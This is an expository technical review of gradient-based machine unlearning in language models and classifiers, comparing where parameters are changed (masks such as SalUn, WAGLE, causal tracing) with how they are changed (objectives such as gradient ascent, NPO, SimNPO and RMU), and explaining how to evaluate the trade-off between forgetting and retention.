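# Gradient-based machine unlearning: does it matter more where a model is changed or how?

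## What unlearning changes in a model, and the two choices behind it

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a machine-learning model after it has been trained. Demand for it comes from privacy law, such as the European right to be forgotten, from copyright and licensing disputes, and from safety policies on dangerous information. Gradient-based unlearning does this by training the model further. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output. Ordinary training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Unlearning uses the same method, but with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material.

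### The task and its yardstick

The training data divide into a forget set, the examples whose knowledge has to go, and a retain set, the examples whose knowledge must survive. The standard of success is the retrained reference model, which starts from scratch and trains on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights, so a procedure yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of retrained ones. It is approximate, to within a tolerance τ, if

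Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where Dist may compare either parameters or behaviour.

A lower score on the forget set is therefore not always better. A model that never read a document may still guess part of its contents, and a model that refuses every question near the topic has moved away from the reference. The definition can also require removing a skill. If a model learned to reason from mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use, and the retrained model lacks that reasoning skill, then unlearning has to remove the skill as well. Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for this dataset-based task, but people use it more loosely. Much work on hazardous knowledge defines its target by topic, without an exact list of training examples, so it has no retrained reference to compare with.

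Retraining would meet the definition by construction, but *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible for large language models because a training run costs so much. Its criteria for an unlearning method therefore include costing less than retraining, as well as changing the unwanted answers, even when the questions are paraphrased, and leaving other answers alone. Deletion requests also tend to arrive one after another, and each would require a new run. In experiments, researchers can afford the reference because they can fine-tune a modest model twice on a small invented corpus, once with the forget set and once without it.

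### One update, two choices

Gradient-based methods repeat a step of this form:

new θ = θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L. The mask m is a list with a zero or one for each parameter, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so parameters with a zero in the mask don't change. The loss usually has two parts. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives it as L = L_forget + λ L_retain, where L_forget lowers performance on the forget set, L_retain protects performance on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

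The choice of mask m determines where the model is changed (localisation), and the choice of loss L determines how (the objective). Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, note that the mask leaves the loss function unchanged and only determines which entries of the gradient reach the parameters. An experimenter can therefore test which choice matters more by holding the loss fixed and swapping the mask for a random one of the same size, or by holding the mask fixed and swapping the loss.

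The two choices can be made separately, but their effects interact. If nearly all of the gradient already falls on a few layers, as Habbati and colleagues found in an image classifier, the choice of mask makes little difference. The objective can also limit which layers change. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes its forgetting loss at an intermediate layer, so the gradient reaches only the layers up to that point, even without a mask.

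### Where a transformer may keep a fact

Localisation presupposes that knowledge has a place. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) process each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector x is

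MLP(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢ, with sᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Each key kᵢ responds to some pattern in the text. Applying a nonlinear function f to the strength of that response gives the memory coefficient sᵢ, which sets how much of the value vector vᵢ the layer adds to its output. In their illustration, a key responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value vector makes "while" more likely as the next word.

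Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and their annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. This supports the idea that keys detect patterns more than the idea that each memory stores one fact. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. Facts may therefore exist only as sums of many value vectors. A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

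This picture implies that unlearning can stop an answer by changing either the value vectors that carry it or the coefficients that retrieve those vectors. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested which of these happens. They made two 7-billion-parameter models unlearn well-known concepts, then restored parts of the original model and scored recovery from 0 to 1. Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients of the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, even with the unlearned model's value vectors still in place. Unlearning had mostly changed how the models retrieved the stored content, which was still usable.

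### Suppression and erasure

That result is suppression, in which the model stops showing knowledge it still holds, rather than erasure, in which the knowledge is gone. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from output alone, so they look inside the model or try to bring the knowledge back. For example, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) grades erasure from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (as absent as in the retrained reference).

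A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. Xu and colleagues found that one method had lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the step size, and that one pass over the forget set brought it back to about 77. On its own, this is weak evidence that the method had only suppressed the knowledge, because a model that had lost it completely could learn the answers again from the forget set. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran a more informative test, retraining on a tenth of the forget set and testing on the rest, where accuracy had been zero. Across six established methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, between 18 and 68 percent of the answers not used in retraining came back.

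Tests that insert activations are harder to interpret. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) copied class-specific features from an original image classifier, amplified tenfold, into its unlearned versions. For most of the 12 methods they tried, the classifier recognised the forgotten class again. So did a model retrained on the retain set from a general pretrained checkpoint, with accuracy of up to 99.6 percent. Jang and colleagues infer that pretraining had left the relevant features in place, which is a fair warning that a reference model can inherit knowledge from its starting checkpoint. But a successful restoration may also partly measure the inserted signal, because later layers can evidently read out knowledge that they never learned. When Kim and colleagues took a language model that had never seen a set of invented facts and gave it a single internal state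 from a model that had, its accuracy on the next word fragment rose from 61 to 100 percent.

### A model with three weights

The difference between precise removal, damage and concealment shows up in a model small enough to work by hand:

output = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃

The weight a = 1 stores the knowledge, and b = c = 0. The forget input (1,1,1) now gives 1 and should give 0. The retain input (0,1,0) gives 0 and should continue to do so. Neither test uses the input (1,0,0), whose output depends only on a.

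| Edit | Forget input (1,1,1) | Retain input (0,1,0) | Untested input (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| c = −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Setting a = 0 is precise because it removes the knowledge and changes nothing else. Setting b = −1 cancels the unwanted output but damages the output on the retain input, which depends on b. Setting c = −1 passes both tests, but the input (1,0,0) still returns 1, and setting c back to 0 restores the original model.

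With a loss of half the squared output on the forget input plus half the squared output on the retain input, gradient descent does not reach a = 0 when all three weights can change. The weights a and c always receive identical updates, because they affect the forget output equally and do not affect the retain output. Their difference therefore stays at 1, and training ends at a = ½, b = 0, c = −½. The model passes both tests but returns ½ on the input (1,0,0). With the same loss, a mask that lets only a change leads to a = 0, and one that lets only c change leads to c = −1. With a mask that lets only b change, the model cannot pass both tests.

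If we instead drop the mask and add a term to the loss that penalises any output on (1,0,0), the only solution left is a = b = c = 0. Localisation thus decides the outcome when the loss allows several solutions, but a more demanding loss can rule out the others. For a large model, however, nobody can list every input that might call up the knowledge.

### Damage, concealment, or neither

Researchers disagree about which of these edits describes unlearning in real networks. Hong and colleagues found evidence that resembles b = −1. When they ran four methods for longer, answers to unrelated questions drifted from the original along with answers about the target. Yang and colleagues found evidence that resembles c = −1. They traced how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the unwanted answer, and found that unlearning strengthened the opposing influences more than it weakened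 the supporting ones. The neurons that carried the knowledge remained, and unlearning added inhibitors. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports both failures across six methods and three models. Either emphasising keywords in the prompt was enough to recover the knowledge, or general performance collapsed.

Real networks may also fit neither edit, because the toy gives the knowledge its own weight. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that squeezes 16 input features into four dimensions, so features have to share space. In one arrangement, features A and B lie in opposite directions on the same axis. Removing B's direction, the counterpart of a = 0, was no longer harmless, because it more than doubled the network's error on A. Training only the output stage to silence B left A untouched, but resetting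 a single number, B's output bias, restored much of the ability to detect B, raising the detection score from 0.504 to 0.820, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the earlier weights, which form the representation, could change as quickly as the output stage, the same reset recovered nothing useful (0.501), though more flexible detectors still found traces of B. So in this network, where the change was made affected how easily the knowledge returned.

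Boglioni and colleagues argue that researchers already have adequate losses and mainly need better localisation, a way to find the right parameters to change. They planted invented personal details in known parameters of language models and found that current methods barely favoured those parameters over others. Training only the right parameters with a plain objective removed the details well, and the e-mail addresses it removed were the hardest to recover by further training. The researchers concede that memory may not be very localised in ordinary networks, where knowledge can spread freely.

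The opposing view is that the objective matters more, because no single set of parameters must change. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also planted knowledge at a known place, a random tenth of the value vectors. Unlearning confined to that tenth gave no better balance of forgetting and retention than unlearning confined to a different tenth. They conclude that many different parameter changes can bring a network to the desired state, though they tested only MLP layers and knowledge planted under artificial constraints. Equal scores also may not mean equal behaviour, since in the three-weight model a = 0 and c = −1 tie on forgetting and retention and differ only on the untested input. Habbati and colleagues did look inside their image classifier, and they too found that a random mask left the forgotten class as recoverable as a targeted one did.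 They argue for objectives that act directly on internal representations, but their evidence comes from one architecture and covers only the forgetting of whole classes.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the objective matters, by comparing loss functions at equal levels of forgetting. Methods that steer the model back towards its earlier behaviour on the forget set ended up about twice as close to the retrained reference as methods that make the unwanted answers less likely. However, the restoring methods had the advantage of using a copy of the model from before it acquired the knowledge, which is available for few deployed systems.

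## The forgetting objectives and the rules for choosing parameters

The standard forgetting losses differ mainly in how strongly they keep lowering the probability of an unwanted answer once it is already unlikely, and this affects how much other knowledge the model loses. Let π be the probability the model assigns to a whole answer y after a prompt x, and |y| the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the answer. Because π is the product of the tokens' probabilities, a long answer can have a very small π even when the model has learned it well.

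### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training minimises −log π. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set:

L_forget = average of log π over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit, because log π falls towards minus infinity as π approaches zero. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. For a one-token answer, the derivative of log π with respect to the token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − π. This derivative is 0.1 when the model gives the answer a probability of 90 percent, and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 1 percent and almost nothing is left to forget.

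Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this undiminished push for what they call catastrophic collapse. They studied it on TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, so a high value means the test finds little difference. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. When the model was trained to forget 5 percent, its general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

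Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

L = average of log π over the forget set − λ × average of log π over the retain set

The forget term still has no lower limit, so training can settle only where the two gradients cancel. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient ascent with gradient difference on the 5 percent task. Gradient ascent reduced a general utility score from 0.62 to 0.00, while gradient difference reduced it only to 0.56. Forget quality stayed below 10⁻⁸ for both. The retain term preserved most of the model's other abilities but didn't bring it any closer to the reference.

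Weighting each token's term can soften the push. Lee and colleagues tested such a variant in their experiments with planted knowledge, multiplying each token's term by its current probability raised to the power 0.1. The weighting has only a weak effect at that setting, since a token with a probability of one in a million still has a weight of 0.25.

### Random labels and refusals

Random labelling trains the model towards a wrong answer instead of away from the right one. Habbati and colleagues trace it to work by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto in 2020. For a classifier, the forget term is

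L_forget = average of −log π(ỹ | x), where ỹ is a random label other than the correct one.

This is the ordinary training loss with the wrong labels, so it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for ỹ and 0 for every other label. The gradient shrinks as the model learns the wrong label. If the model cannot distinguish the forgotten images of a class, their different labels produce conflicting gradients, which cancel once the model spreads its probability evenly over the wrong classes, giving each one ninth when there are ten classes.

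This end point need not resemble the retrained reference. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed a random tenth of the training images from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The reference still classified about 95 percent of the removed images correctly, because they resemble the images that remain. Random labelling came close, at 92 percent. On a membership-inference test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a given image, random labelling scored 37.4 and the reference scored 12.9.

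For language models, the wrong answer is usually a refusal such as "I don't know". *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference optimisation. It has the same lower limit as random labelling, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to refuse common-sense questions.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) starts from a method for teaching models which of two answers people prefer. That method, direct preference optimisation, raises the preferred answer and lowers the other, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer and treated each forget example as a rejected one:

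L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy, the model before unlearning, gives to the same answer, and β is a positive setting. (This copy has seen the forget set, so it is not the retrained reference.) The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start π equals π_ref, so W is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero, and β determines how soon. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues searched β values from 0.05 to 0.2. With β = 0.1, π has to fall to one ten-billionth of its original value before W drops to 0.18. A 50-token answer reaches that point when each token loses 37 percent of its probability. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

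Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in the simple case of logistic regression, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples barely overlap and that the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples, so it doesn't cover the entangled knowledge that makes unlearning hard. Because a logarithm grows without limit, the model also keeps moving away from the original under NPO, though more and more slowly.

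In 2024 the change made a large difference on TOFU. When models had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method compared that raised forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. Increasing λ, the weight on the retain term, also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO makes its facts wrong. A model that never saw the authors would also give fluent wrong answers. The result of comparing two forget terms can therefore depend on how well λ was tuned.

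### SimNPO, and why its push fades

NPO measures success against the original model, and Fan and colleagues argue that this misdirects effort. They trained a model on only half of a forget set, then used NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised. For a given current probability π, an answer gets a smaller weight W if the original model's probability π_ref was high, although it needs more unlearning. Forget quality was also lower for short answers (0.58) than for long ones (0.81). Because W starts at 1 for every example, the early steps can do the same damage as gradient ascent.

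Simply deleting π_ref from W would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. SimNPO replaces the comparison with an average over the answer's length. With p = π^(β/|y|), and leaving out an optional margin that Fan and colleagues set to zero,

L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + p)

and the weight on the gradient-ascent term is (1/|y|) × 2p/(1+p).

If q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, π^(1/|y|), then p = q^β. Fan and colleagues searched values of β from 1.5 to 5.5 on TOFU, so β = 2.5 is a fair example. The last two columns show each method's weight times 1 − q, which is the push on the logit of a one-token answer.

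| Average token probability q | p = q^2.5 | 2p/(1+p) | Push, gradient ascent | Push, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.10 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 | 0.90 | 0.0057 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 0.00002 |

While the model is confident, the two methods push almost equally hard. When confidence has dropped to 10 percent, gradient ascent pushes nine times harder than at the start, and SimNPO pushes about one-fifteenth as hard as it did at the start. Gradient ascent has a factor of 1 in every row. SimNPO's factor, 2p/(1+p), is close to 2p for small p, so it shrinks with p, and it does so faster than 1 − q grows. In practice SimNPO therefore stops by itself, though its gradient never reaches exactly zero.

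Unlike the fading factor, the division by |y| does not change as forgetting proceeds. It evens out answers of different lengths. Fan and colleagues calculate informally that NPO needs fewer steps for a long answer than for a short one, while SimNPO needs about the same number for both. Even without the fading factor, length normalisation improved forget quality over plain gradient difference. In the experiment with the half-memorised forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves.

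The random-label, NPO and SimNPO objectives depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to answers, so their gradients shrink whether training has suppressed the knowledge or erased it.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal state instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU draws a random direction u once, keeps it fixed, and drags the hidden state h of every token in the forget texts towards a point along it:

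L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖²

Here h comes from one chosen layer, and c sets how far the target c·u lies from the origin. Lee and colleagues used layer 21 and c = 2. The gradient with respect to h is 2(h − c·u), so the push shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance and vanishes at the target. Because the target is a definite point, the hidden states can settle there. A retain term keeps the hidden states of ordinary text near their original values.

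RMU needs only texts about the topic, not questions and answers, which makes it suitable for removing hazardous knowledge. The original version also updates only three layers, the last of which is the layer whose hidden states it scrambles, so it specifies where to change the model as well as which loss to use.

### Rules that score gradients

Selection rules determine which entries of the mask m are ones. Most use g_f, the gradient of the forget loss, and some also use g_r, the gradient of the retain loss. They compute these gradients on the original model, before unlearning.

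SalUn uses only the forget set. It scores each weight i individually by |g_f,i|, lets the weights at or above the median change, and freezes the rest. The rule assumes that the knowledge is stored in the weights to which the forget loss is most sensitive. This can fail, as in the three-weight model, where all three weights have a gradient of 1 on the forget input (1,1,1) although only a stores anything. A gradient measures how much changing a weight would affect the output, including by cancelling what another weight contributes.

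The size of the mask also mattered. Fan and colleagues tried to make an image generator forget aeroplanes. With 10 percent of the weights frozen, the model stopped generating aeroplanes, but its other images got worse. With 90 percent frozen, it still generated aeroplanes. In image classification, the best share of weights to freeze rose with the amount of data to forget.

SalUn had little theory behind it until *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offered an argument. If the forget and retain gradients on a weight are both sizeable but their sum is small, they must have opposite signs. Any small enough step on that weight then improves one loss and worsens the other, and freezing the weight avoids this trade-off. The argument is sound, but it supports a mask on the combined gradient, while the mask in the SalUn paper scores only the forget gradient.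 For example, a weight with a forget gradient of 5 and a retain gradient of −4.9 has a sum of only 0.1, so the argument implies freezing it, but SalUn would rank it near the top of the weights to update.

Diagonal Fisher importance squares each example's gradient before averaging:

F_i = average of (∂ log π / ∂θ_i)²

If one example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down by the same amount, the weight scores zero under SalUn and high under Fisher. The diagonal Fisher score treats each weight separately and ignores how weights act together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it in 2017 for the opposite purpose, to protect weights that matter for old tasks while a network learns new ones. Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues published in 2024, shrinks weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the full training data, without further training. Like SalUn,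 a Fisher mask assumes that the weights most sensitive to the data are the ones that store it, and the choice between the two masks may hardly matter. In Habbati and colleagues' image classifier, of the weights in at least one mask, 83 to 94 percent were in both. For two random masks that each cover half of the weights, the figure would be about 33 percent.

WAGLE also picks single weights, but it takes the retain set into account. Jia and colleagues ask what would happen to the forget loss if one weight grew or shrank slightly and the model then readjusted to minimise the retain loss. An exact answer requires the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which is far too large to invert for a language model. They replace it with a single number γ and keep only the leading terms, which gives

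S_i = θ_i g_f,i − (1/γ) g_r,i g_f,i

The product θ_i g_f,i estimates the effect of rescaling the weight itself, and the rest of the formula estimates the effect of the readjustment. WAGLE then selects the weights with the largest absolute scores. In the three-weight model the retain gradient is zero, so the scores are 1 for a and 0 for b and c, and WAGLE selects the right weight. The example favors WAGLE because a weight's size in that model reflects only the knowledge, whereas in a real network every weight already had some value before the model learned the fact.

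WAGLE can become a different rule depending on γ. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP, and to 10,000 or more for two other tasks. For a weight of 0.02 with a retain gradient of 0.000001, the small setting makes the readjustment part 50 times larger than the rescaling part, so the score mostly reflects whether both losses are sensitive to the weight. At 10,000, the readjustment part is negligible and the retain set barely affects the score. The mask is also large. Lee and colleagues let the top 80 percent of weights change when they reproduced the original procedure, and a random mask of that size contains, on average, 80 percent of the weights that WAGLE selects.

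MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024), compares the directions of the two gradients. It replaces the answers in the forget set with random ones, computes the gradient, repeats this several times and averages, then does the same for the retain set. A unit qualifies if its forget gradient is long enough and points in a sufficiently different direction from its retain gradient:

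cos(g_f, g_r) < μ and ‖g_f‖ > σ

The assumption is that a part of the network specialising in the target knowledge will respond differently to the two sets. Since a single weight has no direction beyond its sign, the rule has to be applied to larger units. The original uses LoRA modules, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model, and Lee and colleagues adapted the rule to value vectors. They set μ to 0.95, which excludes only the vectors whose two gradients lie within about 18 degrees of each other.

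### Rules that score activity

The simplest alternative looks at what the model does while it produces the answer. Activation scores, which Chang, Thomason and Jia tested in 2024, use the picture of an MLP layer as a memory. If sᵢ is the coefficient on value vector vᵢ, the score is

A_i = average over the answer's tokens of |sᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖

Lee and colleagues' version then puts the scores on a common scale within each layer and allows the highest-ranking value vectors to change. The method requires no gradients or retain set. It assumes that the vectors that add most to the output hold the fact, but a vector that is active for all kinds of text will also score highly. Boglioni and colleagues point out that, in Chang and colleagues' experiments, such methods identified largely the same neurons for different memorised passages.

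*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) scores neurons by combining activations with gradients. It raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in equal steps, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the actual activation to get the neuron's score. A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest score in its layer. Unlearning can then change the critical neurons' output weights and all of the attention projections, so the method localises only part of the update.

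Causal tracing intervenes instead of just observing. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The procedure has three runs:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter stores all of its hidden states.
2. The experimenter adds noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer produces the answer.
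3. The noisy run is repeated with one hidden state restored from the clean run.

The score of a place, meaning one layer at one token position, is the rise in the correct answer's probability from the noisy run to the restored run. The rule usually selects a layer or a small group of layers. It assumes that a place that can restore a fact also stores it, but a state may restore a fact because the information is passing through from somewhere else. Jia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues in which causal tracing did not reliably predict which layers were best to edit.

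Tracing every component requires a separate run for each, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the scores at once:

score = (a_clean − a_noisy) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is a component's activation, M measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, and the derivative is taken on the noisy run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every attention head, MLP layer or neuron. The estimate treats M as linear between the two activations. If M is flat near the noisy activation and steep further along, the component scores near zero even though restoring its activation would bring back the right answer. SIMU's many small steps reduce this kind of error but require more computation. Attribution patching otherwise rests on the same assumption about storage as causal tracing.

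### AlphaEdit, a comparison from model editing

Model editing also locates knowledge before changing it, but it computes the new weights directly. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang et al., 2025) treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a table that maps keys to values. It finds the key k that the model uses to look up a fact, and a new value v that leads to a different answer, which for unlearning can be a refusal. It then solves for a change Δ that makes (W + Δ)k ≈ v while keeping ΔK₀ ≈ 0, where K₀ is a sample of keys for other knowledge, so the layer's output for those keys barely changes.

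Gradient descent helps find v, but no gradient step changes the weights. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to replace facts, and Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2026 result that such editing methods also work well for unlearning. AlphaEdit is a useful comparison because it protects other knowledge by constraining Δ rather than by using a retain loss. The constraint protects what the model should keep only to the extent that K₀ represents it.

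### Why the reported gains are hard to assign

Most papers introduced a selection rule and an objective together as one method and compared it with other complete methods. RMU specified which three layers to update. SIMU included a second-order optimiser, which scales each step by an estimate of the loss's curvature. If such a method performs better, the gain may come from where the model is changed, from the loss, or from how well the two work together. Habbati and colleagues make this criticism of the work on SalUn.

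Results in two of the original papers partly separate the effect of the forgetting objective from the effect of the parameter choice. Fan and colleagues added the SalUn mask to several existing methods and measured the distance from the retrained reference in percentage points, averaged over four measures. The mask cut this distance from 7.15 to 1.15 with random labels, but only from 4.12 to 4.06 with gradient ascent. The mask's benefit therefore depends too much on the loss for a paper to report it as a single number.

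Jia and colleagues ran WAGLE with gradient difference, refusals and NPO. On TOFU, the loss affected forgetting far more than the mask did. Without a mask, the average forgetting score was 0.52 for gradient difference, 0.72 for refusals and 0.96 for NPO, and WAGLE added at most 0.02 to any of them. Its largest benefit was to utility under NPO, which rose from 0.56 to 0.62. WAGLE helped more on WMDP, where it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 45 to 55 percent with gradient difference and from 38 to 50 percent with NPO, while slightly improving forgetting. The WMDP results are the better evidence for localisation, but they include no comparison with a random mask.

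That omission matters because adding a mask changes both which weights can move and how many. Even freezing weights at random limits the damage that an aggressive loss can do. SIMU's results have the same omission. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, its mask raised exact matches on the retain set from 72 to 78 percent, but it also raised exact matches on the forget set from 10 to 20 percent. A weaker update of any kind could have produced that pattern. On a smaller model, both figures fell. The researchers also tuned the size of the mask for SalUn and WAGLE, a setting that the unmasked versions did not have.

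The table shows which forgetting objectives and parameter-choosing rules were tested together in five papers: the three that introduced SalUn, WAGLE and SIMU, and two later ones by Habbati and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. "Original" marks a pair tested in the paper that introduced the rule, "later" marks a pair tested only in one of the two later papers, and a dash marks a pair not tested in any of the five. Causal tracing and attribution patching came from research on editing and interpretability, which did not use a forgetting loss.

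| Rule and its original unit | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Random labels | Refusals | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn (single weights) | original | – | original | – | – | – | – |
| Diagonal Fisher (single weights) | – | – | later | – | – | – | – |
| WAGLE (single weights) | – | original | – | original | original | – | later |
| MemFlex (LoRA modules) | – | – | – | – | later | – | – |
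| Activation scores (neurons) | – | – | – | – | later | – | – |
| SIMU (neurons) | – | original | – | – | – | – | – |
| Causal tracing (layers) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching (any component) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

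## How two unlearning methods can be compared fairly

Swapping only the mask, or only the loss, shows which of the two caused a difference, but the experimenter still has to decide which resulting model is better. A single score can be misleading. Forgetting usually lowers retention, and lowers it further as training continues. Some methods change the model faster than others, so the ranking can depend on when training stops. The table shows this with invented scores for two methods, A and B, that start from the same model. Scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the mean is the average of forgetting and retention.

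| Training steps | A: forgetting | A: retention | A: mean | B: forgetting | B: retention | B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

At equal levels of forgetting, B retains more than A. Its retention is 0.84 against A's 0.80 when forgetting reaches 0.70, and 0.70 against 0.60 when forgetting reaches 0.90. Comparing the methods at equal step counts instead would favor A at 100 steps and B at 300. A led early only because it progressed faster, and a higher learning rate might have given B the same speed.

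### Scoring the whole trade-off

Comparing whole curves requires a measure of how much of an answer the model still holds. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend extraction strength, which comes from earlier research on memorised training data:

ES = 1 − k/|y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is the smallest number of its opening tokens that the model needs, along with the question, to complete the answer word for word. The model always picks the most probable next token. If it needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. The score is 1 if the model needs only the question and 0 if it cannot produce even the last token.

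Wang and colleagues tested five candidate measures against four kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts and brief retraining. They wanted a measure whose values before and after an attack lie close to a straight line, so that the attack doesn't change which model looks better. Extraction strength did best overall, but it requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that an answer that is right except for a swapped name near the end can score the same as one that is wrong from the first word. That low score is correct if the name is the fact to be forgotten, but it understates what the model still knows if the model has only changed a word of phrasing.

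Lee and colleagues build two scores from this measure:

forget strength FS = 1 − average ES on the forget set

retain strength RS = average ES on the retain set

To get a whole curve from one unlearned model, they mix its weights with those of the original, a technique that Wang and colleagues had proposed for comparing methods:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_unlearned

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models, from untouched to fully unlearned. The area under the extraction strength curve (AUES) summarises them. With FS on the horizontal axis,

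AUES = ∫ RS d(FS)

To apply this to A and B, we treat the table's forgetting and retention as FS and RS and join the points with straight lines. Between FS = 0.20 and FS = 0.90, the area under A's curve is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.565. The area under B's is 0.589, so B does better. Both curves have to cover the same range, because a curve that extends further has more area under it. Lee and colleagues unlearn each model until FS is close to 1 before they mix, which keeps the ranges similar.

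AUES also counts levels of damage that nobody would accept in practice. MU95 is measured at one tolerable level instead. It is TOFU's forget quality, a p-value, when the general utility score has fallen to 95 percent of its original value. A similar calculation from the table, with retention in place of utility, gives a threshold of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A reaches it at a forgetting score of 0.425, and B at 0.575. Lee and colleagues report MU95 as a logarithm, so −9 is better than −14. Even −9 corresponds to a tiny p-value, so a method can have the better MU95 while its model is still easy to tell apart from the reference.

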